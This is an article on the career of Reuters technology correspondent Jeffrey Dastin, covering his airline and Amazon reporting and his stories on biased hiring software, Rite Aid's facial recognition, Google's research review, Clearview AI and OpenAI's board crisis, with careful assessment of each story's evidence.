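# Jeffrey Dastin: career of a Reuters technology correspondent

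## From airlines to Amazon, 2014–2022

Jeffrey Dastin is a Reuters technology correspondent in San Francisco who reports on artificial intelligence companies. He joined Reuters in 2014 and covered US airlines from New York for about two years, then began covering Amazon. During his time on that beat, he and his colleagues obtained hundreds of the company's internal documents.

Reuters sells its stories to other outlets, and one of Dastin's early airline stories ran both on a local news site in Illinois and on a business site in the Gulf. Reuters also sells to investors, whose needs influence how it deploys reporters. In February 2017, Tiffany Wu, then its Americas managing editor, announced a new line-up of company reporters and told staff that the agency wanted to "better serve buy-side clients", meaning firms that invest money. Roush (2017), in *Reuters makes changes to industries and companies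 beats*, published her memo, which is the main public source on Dastin's early career. Each reporter on Wu's list had a beat, which is the set of companies or the subject a reporter is assigned to cover.

Most of the agency's other conventions appear in *Amazon partnered with China propaganda arm to win Beijing’s favor, document shows* (Stecklow and Dastin, 2021), a December 2021 story about how the retailer courted the Chinese government. Its headline opens with "Special Report", Reuters' label for a long investigation or profile built on many interviews or documents. The byline, under the headline, names the main authors. The reporting credit at the foot lists Steve Stecklow in London, Dastin in San Francisco and the Shanghai newsroom, and names the editor. The opening scene comes from two anonymous sources, whose identities the reporters know but the story withholds. Reuters uses another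 label, "exclusive", for news it reports first.

Reuters journalists work under the Trust Principles, which date from 1941 and commit the company to integrity, independence and freedom from bias. In practice, reporters keep their opinions out of stories, ask the people or companies concerned to respond to the findings, and include their answers. The subjects Dastin chooses and the critics he quotes are therefore poor evidence of his own views.

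### The airlines beat

Dastin joined Reuters from Yale, where he earned a history degree. Wu picked out three pieces from Dastin's time as US airlines correspondent: an analysis of winter cancellations, news about a fight over government subsidies, and a report from aboard a flight to Cuba.

The storm analysis appeared in April 2015. TradeArabia's *JetBlue earliest to cancel during storms, says fewer refunds result* (2015) gives the main finding at the top: JetBlue, the fifth-biggest US airline by passengers, consistently canceled flights sooner than its rivals when storms hit the Northeast. Dastin worked from non-public figures held by FlightView, a flight information company. They covered December 2012 to March 2015 and showed how many flights each airline scrapped, and how many of those it scrapped at least 12 hours before departure. He compared the carriers in New York and Boston because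 these were the wintry cities to which all five of the largest airlines flew from across the country. The figures for the last of the three winters, as Lincoln Daily News published them, were these:

| Airline | New York: cancellations made 12+ hours ahead | New York: share of flights canceled | Boston: cancellations made 12+ hours ahead | Boston: share of flights canceled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
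| JetBlue | 69% | 3.0% | 83% | 4.4% |
| United | 58% | 7.1% | 74% | 6.1% |
| Delta | 48% | 7.3% | 59% | 6.2% |
| Southwest | 46% | 7.5% | 63% | 5.2% |
| American (with US Airways) | 40% | 7.7% | 58% | 7.2% |

An airline that cancels a flight early can move the plane and crew to where they will be needed after the storm, and spare passengers a pointless trip to the airport. JetBlue had a financial reason to try this, having blamed winter weather for a $35 million drop in operating income in early 2014. It reviewed its policy, and the next winter it canceled 2.9% of flights across its network, down from 3.9%.

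It is harder to tell whether the early decisions caused the low totals. In New York, the airlines fall in the same order in both columns, from JetBlue down to American. In Boston they don't, because United canceled early more often than Southwest but still canceled a larger share of its flights overall. JetBlue's rivals also had more hubs and, except for Southwest, far more international flights, and a United manager told Dastin that canceling an international flight does more damage later. The story said only that the tactic "may help" customers arrive. Wu's later summary, that the data revealed which carriers were best to fly in winter storms, went a little further than a comparison of two cities can support.

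In the subsidy fight, Delta, United and American accused the governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates of paying Emirates, Etihad and Qatar Airways $42 billion over a decade, in breach of the Open Skies agreements that lift restrictions on flights between the countries. The Gulf airlines denied receiving subsidies. Reuters' *US aviation giants split on Gulf carrier subsidy* described how the campaign divided the three US airlines from Boeing and FedEx. In August 2015, FedEx's air cargo unit joined JetBlue, Atlas Air and Hawaiian in a coalition to defend the agreements, according to Reuters' *New US airline group backs Gulf carriers in Open Skies dispute* (2015). That October, anonymous sources said in a Reuters story carried by Fortune (2015) that antitrust officials at the Justice Department had warned of higher fares and fewer choices if the administration blocked new Gulf flights.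 No US agency was previously known to have voiced doubts about the airlines' demands. Wu credited Dastin with breaking news on the infighting but named no particular story, and Reuters also covered the dispute from Washington, so these reports are best attributed to the agency as a whole.

On August 31, 2016, Dastin flew from Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to Santa Clara, Cuba, on the JetBlue flight that reopened scheduled airline service from the United States after more than 50 years. VINnews' *Santa Clara, Cuba* (2016) includes his photograph of passengers boarding. Reuters' *JetBlue completes first U.S. commercial flight to Cuba in over 50 years* (2016) covers both the diplomacy and the airline economics. Regular travelers occupied nearly half of the 150 seats, and officials and journalists were also aboard. Robert Mann, an industry consultant, expected airlines to lose money on Cuba at first.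 He thought they had probably offered to serve lesser-known cities to please the US officials who would award the Havana routes. An agreement between the two governments limited Havana flights to 20 round trips a day.

Insurance Journal lists two of Dastin's smaller stories from this beat. One, written with Victoria Bryan in December 2015, was about airlines that banned hoverboards over the risk of fire. The other, from February 2016, was about a surge in travel insurance sales during the Zika outbreak.

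### The move to Amazon

Dastin joined the technology team in December 2016 to cover Amazon and e-commerce from San Francisco, under the editor Jonathan Weber. Alana Wise, who had covered the presidential campaign for a year, worked alongside him for about a month before taking over the airlines beat. Joe White, the transportation editor, told colleagues that he expected to hear from Dastin often, since Amazon was "contemplating its own air force", according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Dastin began the new beat with a data analysis of Amazon's air cargo operation, for which two years of airline reporting had prepared him well.

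In May 2017 Dastin drew on 21 interviews for a story about the bots that retailers use to track one another's prices online. Much of his coverage was routine company news, such as Amazon's 2022 increase in Prime membership fees in Europe. He also wrote about automation, including a recruiting tool that Amazon had scrapped.

In an interview excerpted by Talking Biz News, Dastin described how he got one of his automation stories, an exclusive on Amazon's box-packing machines. The machines boxed customer orders, a job held by thousands of warehouse workers. Dastin had been asking a source about robotic hands that could grasp products when the source told him that this was "not the real story". The source explained that the hands were too experimental for Amazon to use widely, but the packing machines were not. Dastin recalled going to events to introduce himself to people who might know more,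 then having to earn their trust over time. One of the hardest facts to pin down was how many jobs the machines would replace.

### The 2021 investigation of Amazon's lobbying

In November 2021 Reuters published a special report by Dastin, Chris Kirkham and Aditya Kalra on Amazon's campaign against privacy laws in the United States. Pixel Envy's *The Amazon Lobbyists Fighting Against Consumer Privacy Protections* confirms the byline. The central finding, according to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021), was that in recent years the company had killed or undermined privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states.

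The reporters reviewed hundreds of internal Amazon documents and interviewed more than 70 lobbyists, advocates, policymakers and legislative staff, along with nine former employees of Amazon's policy and legal departments. They also used public-records requests to get emails between lobbyists and officials.

The story centers on Jay Carney, a former White House press secretary whom Amazon hired in 2015. Under Carney, the lobbying and public-policy staff grew from two dozen people to about 250. A 2018 review of executives' goals named him the "primary owner" of an effort to change or block rules that would slow the growth of devices running Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Bills killed or weakened in "over 20 states" were described in the review as successes. In the margin of a draft strategy memo from 2015, the communications executive Drew Herdener wrote, "We want policymakers and press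 to fear us". Carney took a version to the board that November that stated the aim more politely.

Amazon measured this work much as it measures the rest of its business. In a program called "watering the flowers", staff cultivated politicians and logged every contact in a shared database that ranked officials by strategic importance. They were supposed to offer each top-tier official a meeting, a site visit or a campaign donation at least once a year. By mid-2017 staff had logged 1,000 such meetings in North and South America, 30% more than a year earlier. Managers circulated each employee's figures every quarter.

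The state cases show several ways of beating a bill:

- In Washington, Amazon's home state, lobbyists persuaded legislators to insert alternative language, often word for word, into a bill on biometric data such as voice recordings and face scans. Amazon took no public position and let trade groups that it funded oppose the bill at hearings. After the law passed in 2017, its policy team reported internally that it would have "little, if any, direct impact on Amazon's practices".
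- In Illinois, an Amazon manager asked the governor to veto a bill that required companies to get consent before tracking people's smartphones. She passed on a trade group's warning about jobs. The governor vetoed the bill, giving the same reason, days after Amazon had announced a search for a second headquarters that Chicago wanted to host.
- In California, Assemblyman Jordan Cunningham tried from 2019 to make companies get consent before they collected or shared voice recordings. Amazon argued in 2021 that this would hurt disabled people. It had paid $30,000 to a marketing firm whose founder, Debra Ruh, opposed the bill and at first denied ever having worked with Amazon. Ruh later apologized for the denial. The bill passed the Assembly 63–0, and Cunningham then withdrew it until 2022 on the advice of a Senate committee chair, who cited opposition from technology firms.

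In Virginia, by contrast, State Senator David Marsden, a Democrat, confirmed to Reuters that Amazon had drafted the privacy bill he introduced and that an Amazon contract lobbyist had given him the text. The bill, which passed in February 2021, let companies track internet searches to build marketing profiles and collect some smart-speaker recordings without consent. It also barred consumers from suing over violations. Amazon's political donations in the state had risen from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. Marsden called the law a compromise that gave consumers something where they previously had nothing. Leonard Bennett, a consumer lawyer, called it "anti-consumer" and said consumer advocates had learned of it only shortly before it passed.

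Amazon did lose in California in 2018, when a law it had opposed gave consumers the right to see the data that companies hold on them. Amazon later extended that access to all its US customers, and seven Reuters reporters requested their own files. A companion story, *The intimate private details Amazon knows about us* (2021), described what they received. Amazon had more than 90,000 Alexa recordings of one reporter's family from December 2017 to June 2021, about 70 a day, including some of young children. Another reporter's file logged Kindle reading sessions to the millisecond. Ibraheem Samirah, one of the few Virginia legislators to vote against the Amazon bill, requested his file at Reuters' suggestion. It contained more than 1,000 of his phone contacts and showed which part of the Quran he had listened to on a particular day.

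Amazon called the premise of the investigation "flawed" and said the reporters had drawn wrong conclusions from early, incomplete drafts. It said Herdener's note was an editing remark on an unfinished document and the 2018 goals were out of date. The company also said it protected customers' privacy, did not sell their data, and had opposed "poorly crafted" state bills partly because it wanted one federal law rather than a patchwork of state laws. When Reuters asked which federal bill it had supported, Amazon named none and instead offered three public statements by executives. Reuters checked these and found that the executives had opposed such a law, opposed parts of existing state protections, or argued for measures the industry favored.

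The objection about drafts is somewhat valid for the Herdener note but much less so for the rest. A better reason for caution is that Amazon's lobbyists, whose managers graded them on results, claimed some of the victories for themselves in internal updates. A governor may have had his own reasons for a veto. But the Washington emails came from public records, and Marsden spoke on the record about who wrote his bill, so in those two states the evidence does not depend on the lobbyists' own claims.

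### India, China and the 2022 award

The lobbying story was the third in a series, and the first two were about India. RealClearInvestigations lists all three under Kalra's name. One of the India stories showed how Amazon secretly favored big sellers on its Indian site and got around rules meant to protect small retailers. The other showed how it made knockoffs of other companies' goods and manipulated search results to promote its own. Amazon said it had always complied with Indian law and did not favor its own brands in search. In October 2021, after the second story, US Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to stop large platforms from favoring their own products. Reuters noted the sequence but did not claim to have caused the bill.

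In December, Stecklow and Dastin published a report on Amazon's business in China, based on a 2018 briefing document prepared for a trip by Carney to Beijing and on interviews with more than two dozen people who had worked on that business. Amazon had worked with a state propaganda agency to create China Books, a section of its US site that eventually offered more than 90,000 publications. The section brought in little money, but staff saw it as a way to protect the Kindle, which Amazon was selling in China without all the licenses it needed. By the end of 2017, China accounted for more than 40% of Kindle device sales worldwide. Two people also told the reporters that Amazon had stopped allowing customer ratings and reviews on its Chinese site after Beijing objected to a poor review of a book by President Xi Jinping. Amazon replied that it complied with the law wherever it operated, and that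 a bookseller should offer diverse perspectives, including books that some people find objectionable.

In 2022 the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), which runs annual awards for journalism about the region, gave Reuters its top prize for business reporting in the global category for "The Amazon Files", by Kalra, Dastin and Stecklow. The judges praised the series for using confidential documents to expose a gulf between Amazon's public statements and its practices "in some major Asian markets", and mentioned the specialized software the reporters used to search the files (SOPA, 2022).

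The prize probably did not cover the US lobbying investigation. The judges mentioned only Asia, and Kirkham, who shared the byline on the lobbying story, is not among the winners. The three winners fit the India and China stories. SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2022) explains that an entry could be a package of related stories, judged as a whole, but it does not list the stories in this entry.

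## First stories about AI, 2018–2022

Dastin began writing about artificial intelligence (AI) years before it became his beat. While covering Amazon and working on the lobbying investigation, he also wrote or co-wrote stories about AI systems at Amazon, Rite Aid, Google and Clearview AI. He relied on insiders, many of them anonymous, for the first three, while his main source for the Clearview AI story was the company's chief executive.

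### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon began building software in 2014 to pick out the best job applicants and had given up on it by early 2017. Dastin broke the news on October 10, 2018, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which carried only his byline. He relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project and quoted no internal documents.

The team worked in Amazon's engineering office in Edinburgh and grew to around a dozen people. Amazon was about to hire on a huge scale, and one source said the company wanted an engine that could take 100 resumes and return the top five. The tool rated each candidate from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realized that the tool was not treating men and women alike for software and other technical jobs.

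The tool relied on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written. According to Dastin's sources, the bias crept in like this:

1. The team used resumes that people had sent to Amazon over ten years. Most came from men.
2. It built 500 computer models, each for a particular job and location, and taught each one to recognize some 50,000 terms from those resumes.
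3. The models learned to give little importance to common skills, such as the ability to write various kinds of code. Nearly every applicant for a technical job listed these, so they did little to separate one person from another.
4. Other wording counted for more. The models favored verbs that were more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.
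5. Amazon edited the models to treat those particular terms neutrally. It had no guarantee that the models would not find other terms that worked the same way.

Dastin's sources did not explain what the models were supposed to predict, so it is unclear why they penalized the word "women's." Suppose 800 men and 200 equally qualified women had applied, and Amazon had hired one in ten of each. Applicants with "women's" on their resumes would have done as well as everyone else, and nothing in the data would have led a model that predicted hiring to penalize the word. The models could have learned the penalty if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, in which case they were copying the company's past decisions. They could also have learned it, even if every past decision had been fair, by scoring people on how closely they resembled past applicants.

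Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random, because the underlying data was faulty. Executives lost hope in it. Silicon Republic's *It turns out Amazon's AI hiring tool discriminated against women* (2018), published the next day, gave a simpler account, in which Amazon had to scrap the tool because it was "sexist". But a tool that performed this badly might well have been scrapped even if it had treated men and women equally. The article also described all five sources as machine-learning specialists who had worked on the software, which was more than Dastin had revealed.

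Amazon seems to have changed its response during the day. In the version of the story that Arab News (2018) carried, the company declined to comment on the tool and said it was committed to diversity. In the final Reuters version, Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked at them. Both accounts can be true only if looking at the recommendations does not count as evaluating candidates.

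The story therefore does not establish that any woman lost a job because of the tool, or give the size of the gap between men's and women's scores. Researchers can fairly cite it as an example of a model that picked up bias from its data if they make clear that the evidence is anonymous testimony, but a lawyer could not fairly cite it as a proven case of hiring discrimination. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, acknowledged in the story that such discrimination cases would be very hard to bring, since applicants might never know that software had been used to assess them.

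Amazon kept a much weaker version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. One source said that a new team in Edinburgh was already trying again, with a focus on diversity. Other companies were also using AI in hiring. HireVue, a startup whose customers included Unilever and Hilton, analyzed candidates' speech and facial expressions in video interviews. LinkedIn offered employers rankings of candidates, although John Jersin, one of its vice presidents, told Dastin that he would not trust any AI system of the time to make a hiring decision on its own.

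### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

Dastin next wanted to examine how a private company used facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image against a database of known faces. He heard that Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, had a program. In an account excerpted in *How Reuters investigated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition* (Roush, 2020), he recalled that he kept going because early sources told him about one supplier's links to China and problems with another's system.

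The Reuters investigation *Rite Aid put facial recognition systems in hundreds of US stores* (July 2020) reported that the chain had installed the technology in 200 of its roughly 2,400 stores over about eight years. Cameras compared customers' faces with images of people Rite Aid had previously seen doing something it considered criminal. If the software found a match, it sent an alert to a security agent's phone. The agent was supposed to check the match and could then tell the customer to leave.

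Dastin has the only byline on Insurance Journal's copy of the story, though more than one Reuters journalist worked on it. They drew on thousands of pages of internal documents from Rite Aid and its suppliers, and on interviews with more than 40 people. Rite Aid would not disclose which stores had the cameras, so between October 2019 and July 2020 the journalists visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles, and found cameras in 33.

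In a separate note on the method, Reuters (2020) explained how it worked out who lived near each store. It took the small census areas within a quarter of a mile of each Manhattan store and three-quarters of a mile of each Los Angeles store, because Los Angeles is less dense. It then calculated their demographics from Census Bureau survey estimates for 2014 to 2018. The main comparisons were these:

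| Stores compared | Stores with cameras | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both cities, poorer areas | 17 of 25 | 68% |
| Both cities, wealthier areas | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Both cities, wealth of area unclear | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Manhattan, same risk rating, non-white areas | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Manhattan, same risk rating, white areas | 2 of 10 | 20% |

Stores in the two cities were also more than three times as likely to have cameras in areas where people of color made up the largest racial or ethnic group. Rite Aid said race played no part in its decisions and that it chose stores based on their theft histories, crime data and the condition of the sites.

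The last two rows of the table come from a 2016 company spreadsheet in which Rite Aid gave 20 higher-earning Manhattan stores the same rating for risk of loss. If Rite Aid had placed cameras according to risk, the two groups should have had similar numbers. If it had chosen ten of the 20 stores at random, a split this uneven would have come up only about 2% of the time. The sample is small, though, and the risk at some stores may have changed in the four years before the visits. The figures make Rite Aid's explanation look incomplete, but they don't establish its motives.

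Ten current and former security agents said the first system, made by FaceFirst, regularly misidentified people. FaceFirst's chief executive, Peter Trepp, said facial recognition generally worked well whatever a person's skin tone, and declined to discuss Rite Aid. Dastin had trouble finding a misidentified customer because staff often forgot the customers' names and shoppers typically didn't know about the software. Tristan Jackson-Stankunas, who is Black, said a manager at a Los Angeles store ordered him to leave in 2016 over a photo of another Black man, taken at a different store in 2013. The Los Angeles store had FaceFirst by then, but Reuters could not confirm that the software had flagged him.

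The China connection was weaker. A later supplier, DeepCam, worked with a Chinese firm whose largest outside investor was a Chinese government fund, but Reuters found no evidence that Rite Aid's data had gone to China. Insurance Journal still put "China-Linked" in its headline.

Rite Aid had defended the program for months. In the week before publication, after Reuters sent the company its findings, Rite Aid said it had stopped using the software. It later said all the cameras were off. Rite Aid attributed the decision to a review by its new leaders and a "larger industry conversation" about facial recognition, but Fortune (2023) credited the Reuters investigation with triggering it, which the timing makes likely.

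On December 19, 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, filed a complaint against Rite Aid and announced a settlement. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. A federal judge entered the order on February 26, 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*.

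The FTC's complaint (2023) went well beyond the Reuters findings on accuracy because the agency could draw on records of the alerts. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the database. A single entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. Employees called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with an image they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

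The regulator's figures, which covered the whole chain, showed that about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the technology. Some of that gap probably comes from Rite Aid's policy of giving priority to "urban" areas. The policy is less likely to explain the gap of more than three to one that Reuters found, because Reuters compared only stores in two big cities.

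Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, which it said concerned a pilot program in a limited number of stores. The program ran for eight years and covered 200 stores, which is large for a pilot. The company also said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began investigating, so the case came after the Reuters story reached Rite Aid. It is less clear whether the story prompted the case, and the FTC did not mention Reuters when it announced the settlement.

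### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

Dastin wrote his third AI story with Paresh Dave, who is listed first on the byline. Reuters published the story, *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, on December 23, 2020, three weeks into a public dispute between Google and some of its AI researchers.

The dispute concerned Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team at Google with Margaret Mitchell and left the company that month. Gebru said Google had fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper arguing that AI that mimics language could disadvantage marginalized groups. Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, the executive in charge of research, said the paper had dwelt on possible harms without discussing efforts to address them.

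Dave and Dastin reported that this was part of a wider change. Google already reviewed papers for problems such as disclosing trade secrets, but it had added a review for "sensitive topics", which three employees said began in June 2020. Researchers were to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on such a topic. Internal webpages listed dozens of them, including China, the oil industry, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. The reporters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new process, so their story does not explain her departure.

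They found three papers that Google had asked researchers to make less critical of its technology:

- The first was about recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos on YouTube. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. In the published paper, the researchers wrote instead that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. They also removed all references to Google products.
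- The second was about AI for understanding a foreign language. One source said that the researchers had softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after reviewers asked them to.
- The third showed that AI could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers cut a discussion of the legal risks after a review that took more than 100 emails.

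The evidence is strongest for the first paper. The reporters had the manager's message read to them and saw a draft they could compare with the published version. They had a single source for the translation paper. The manager's full message was more balanced than the headline suggests, although the changes that followed went mostly in one direction.

Google declined to comment. Mitchell said on the record that if Google blocked suitable research for reasons other than its quality, it would become "a serious problem of censorship". Three other staff researchers shared her belief that the company was starting to interfere with studies of possible harms.

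In early 2021 Google promised to change its oversight of research. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* drew on a recording of a staff meeting at which Dean told researchers that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and that a senior colleague would clarify the rules. Google was testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and most papers would need no extra vetting. The company had by then ousted two prominent women from its research staff, and executives said they were trying to regain trust. Dave and Dastin's reporting had made the review public, but anger over the two departures probably put more pressure on the company.

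Reuters also obtained a February 2021 email that supported the December story with details of the edits. In it, Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper on training data, said Google's lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and called such edits "deeply insidious". Google denied trying to control the paper's tone and said it had corrected legal terms that the researchers had used inaccurately. That could explain cutting a word like "breach", but it does not explain well why "dangers" was replaced, since it is not a legal term.

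### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Dastin and Dave shared a byline again in March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, on an exclusive about Clearview AI. The US company sells a search engine for faces, mainly to American police. A user submits a photo of someone, and the software looks for the same face among images taken from the web.

Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's chief executive, told the reporters that Ukraine's defense ministry had begun using the service on Saturday, March 12, according to Reuters' *Ukraine has started using Clearview AI's facial recognition during war* (2022). Clearview was providing it free. Ton-That said the company had more than 10 billion photos, including over 2 billion from VKontakte, a Russian social network. The VKontakte photos made the service potentially useful in this war because they gave Ukraine a better chance of identifying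 Russians.

The reporters also saw a copy of a letter in which Ton-That offered Ukraine his help. He proposed using the technology to identify Russian operatives and the dead, reunite refugees with their families, and expose false social media posts about the war. Lee Wolosky, a former US diplomat who advised Clearview, said the authorities could also use it to vet people at checkpoints.

Almost all of this came from people with an interest in promoting Clearview. Ukraine's defense ministry did not reply to the reporters, and Ton-That said he did not know exactly how the ministry was using the technology. The ministry for digital transformation had earlier said only that it was considering offers from American AI companies. The headline nevertheless presented the defense ministry's use of the software as fact.

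The reporters checked one of Ton-That's technical claims. He had written that the software could identify dead people even when their faces were damaged. Research for the US Department of Energy had found that decomposition made facial recognition less effective, while a 2021 conference paper had reported promising results.

Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the New York campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, warned that the software could misidentify people at checkpoints or in battle. Police use of facial recognition had already led to unfair arrests, and he said a wrong match in a war could get civilians killed. He thought identifying the dead was probably the least dangerous use but doubted that anyone could control the technology once it was in a war zone.

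Ton-That replied that nobody should rely on Clearview alone to identify a person, and that he did not want anyone to use it to violate the Geneva Conventions. Users in Ukraine were receiving training and had to enter a case number and a reason before each search. These entries would leave a record of who had searched for whom, but a soldier at a checkpoint would still have to decide whether to believe a match.

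Clearview also faced privacy lawsuits in the United States over how it had built its database, and authorities in several countries, including Britain and Australia, had found its practices illegal. The company compared its collection of images to the way Google's search engine works.

UNC School of Law's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry Uses Controversial Facial Recognition Software* soon cited the story. Its opening sentence credited Reuters with the news but omitted that the claim came from Clearview's chief executive. Within a month, *Clearview AI used in Ukraine to identify deceased soldiers* (Hill, 2022) provided firmer reporting on one of the proposed uses, describing how the technology was used on the war dead.

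## Covering AI companies since 2023

Dastin's coverage shifted gradually from Amazon to AI companies, most likely during 2023. Reuters does not seem to have announced the change, so the date is an inference from his bylines. He reported on Amazon's layoffs early that year and later on its AI launches, and he was soon writing about Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The two beats overlapped because Amazon was selling AI services to other businesses and investing billions of dollars in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

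By 2025, Dastin's coverage had clearly shifted away from Amazon. His entry in Prowly's media database, *Jeffrey Dastin*, lists 11 stories from that year, none of them about the company. They include two Anthropic model launches, a new Microsoft team working on AI for medical diagnosis, Meta's plan to buy a chip startup, and a US Army deal with the software company Palantir worth up to $10 billion. By then, another Reuters reporter, Greg Bensinger, was getting the inside news from Amazon. His story *Amazon loses VP helping lead development of artificial general intelligence* drew on the company's internal communications, much as Dastin's lobbying investigation had.

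### The letter to OpenAI's board

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board accused Altman of a lack of candor that hindered its work, and the company would not explain the accusation, according to Fortune (2023). More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Altman was back by the following Tuesday night.

A day later, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The report cited two anonymous sources, who called the letter and the discovery key developments ahead of the ouster. The sources also made the much weaker claim that the letter was one item in a longer list of the board's grievances.

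The discovery apparently came from a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". One source said some people at OpenAI thought it could be a breakthrough in the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the story described as AI smarter than humans. With a great deal of computing power, the new model could solve certain math problems, though only at a grade-school level. Researchers cared about this because the language models of the time predicted the next word and could give different answers to the same question. A math problem has one right answer, so a model that solved such problems reliably might be reasoning in a way that would carry over to scientific research.

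Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The researchers who wrote it did not immediately respond to the reporters, and the two sources did not specify which dangers it described. The story therefore does not explain how a model that did grade-school math might threaten humanity, though it notes that computer scientists have long discussed the risks of superintelligent machines.

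Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, offered some corroboration. She had reportedly mentioned Q* to employees that Wednesday and said that the board had received a letter. But after publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that Murati had been telling staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on its accuracy. If so, her message was partly based on the reporters' own questions. The Verge, a technology news site, then cited an anonymous source who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

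Reuters also toned down its headline. An early version said the letter triggered Altman's ouster, while the later one said only that the warning came before it.

What has come out since points mostly to a loss of trust in Altman:

- In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.
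- In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.
- In October 2025 a deposition by Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had told Altman of the decision, became public. Sutskever had sent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence consisted of screenshots from Murati, the subject of a November 2025 column in The Information.

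Sutskever also testified that, after the firing, Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about merging with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The merger could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of both companies.

The part of the story about the technology has held up better than the part about the firing. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was continuing the Q* work under the name Strawberry, and that September the company released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Q* was real, and the researchers were right to be optimistic about it. No copy of the letter seems to have become public, however, and people who took part in the firing do not give it as much importance in their accounts as the first headline did.

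### Intel's lost discount

Dastin also contributed to an October 2024 Reuters special report on the chipmaker Intel and its attempted recovery under Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive. The report drew on accounts from about four dozen insiders. Intel makes chips in its own factories but pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to produce some of them. TSMC had been giving Intel a discount of about 40%, but withdrew it after Gelsinger publicly questioned Taiwan's stability. Gelsinger left Intel about a month after the report appeared, but there is little reason to think the report caused his departure, since the company was already losing billions of dollars.

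### The profile of Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 and later took charge of Google's AI work. In *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"*, Dastin (2025) described Hassabis as a scientist whose pursuit of advanced AI and desire for control had at times worked against Google's profits. Dastin had the only byline. Reuters interviewed more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, and dozens of other people at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in the wider industry. Alphabet declined to make Hassabis available, so Dastin quoted him from podcasts, a documentary and a 2019 book.

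The new material included DeepMind's attempt to use AI for financial trading. In December 2015, a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, met Hassabis in London. According to meeting notes that one person read to Reuters, Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo program and said its mission was first to "solve" intelligence and then "everything else". After that, the person said, talk of markets sounded "grubby". The two sides kept talking, and the project appears as DeepTick in notes from a later meeting.

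DeepMind eventually decided to do the research without BlackRock. Joe Fenton, a product manager with a background in physics and corporate finance, ran the project, which involved more than 20 researchers and engineers. Markets proved hard to predict. One former employee said the AI sometimes beat the market in simulations, but three people said Hassabis's attention was elsewhere, and the project "fizzled out". Four people told Dastin that staff were surprised Hassabis did not make it a priority.

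DeepTick is better evidence of Hassabis's interests than of Google missing out on a fortune because of his choices. Trading systems often do well in simulations and then fail with real money, and the former employees said the problem had been difficult.

The profile also revealed, citing four people, that OpenAI's leaders approached Hassabis about working together around 2019. Two of the four sources described a dinner in Silicon Valley at which an OpenAI executive proposed that if either company got close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two teams should collaborate. The aim was to keep either company from cutting corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to let DeepMind go ahead on its own.

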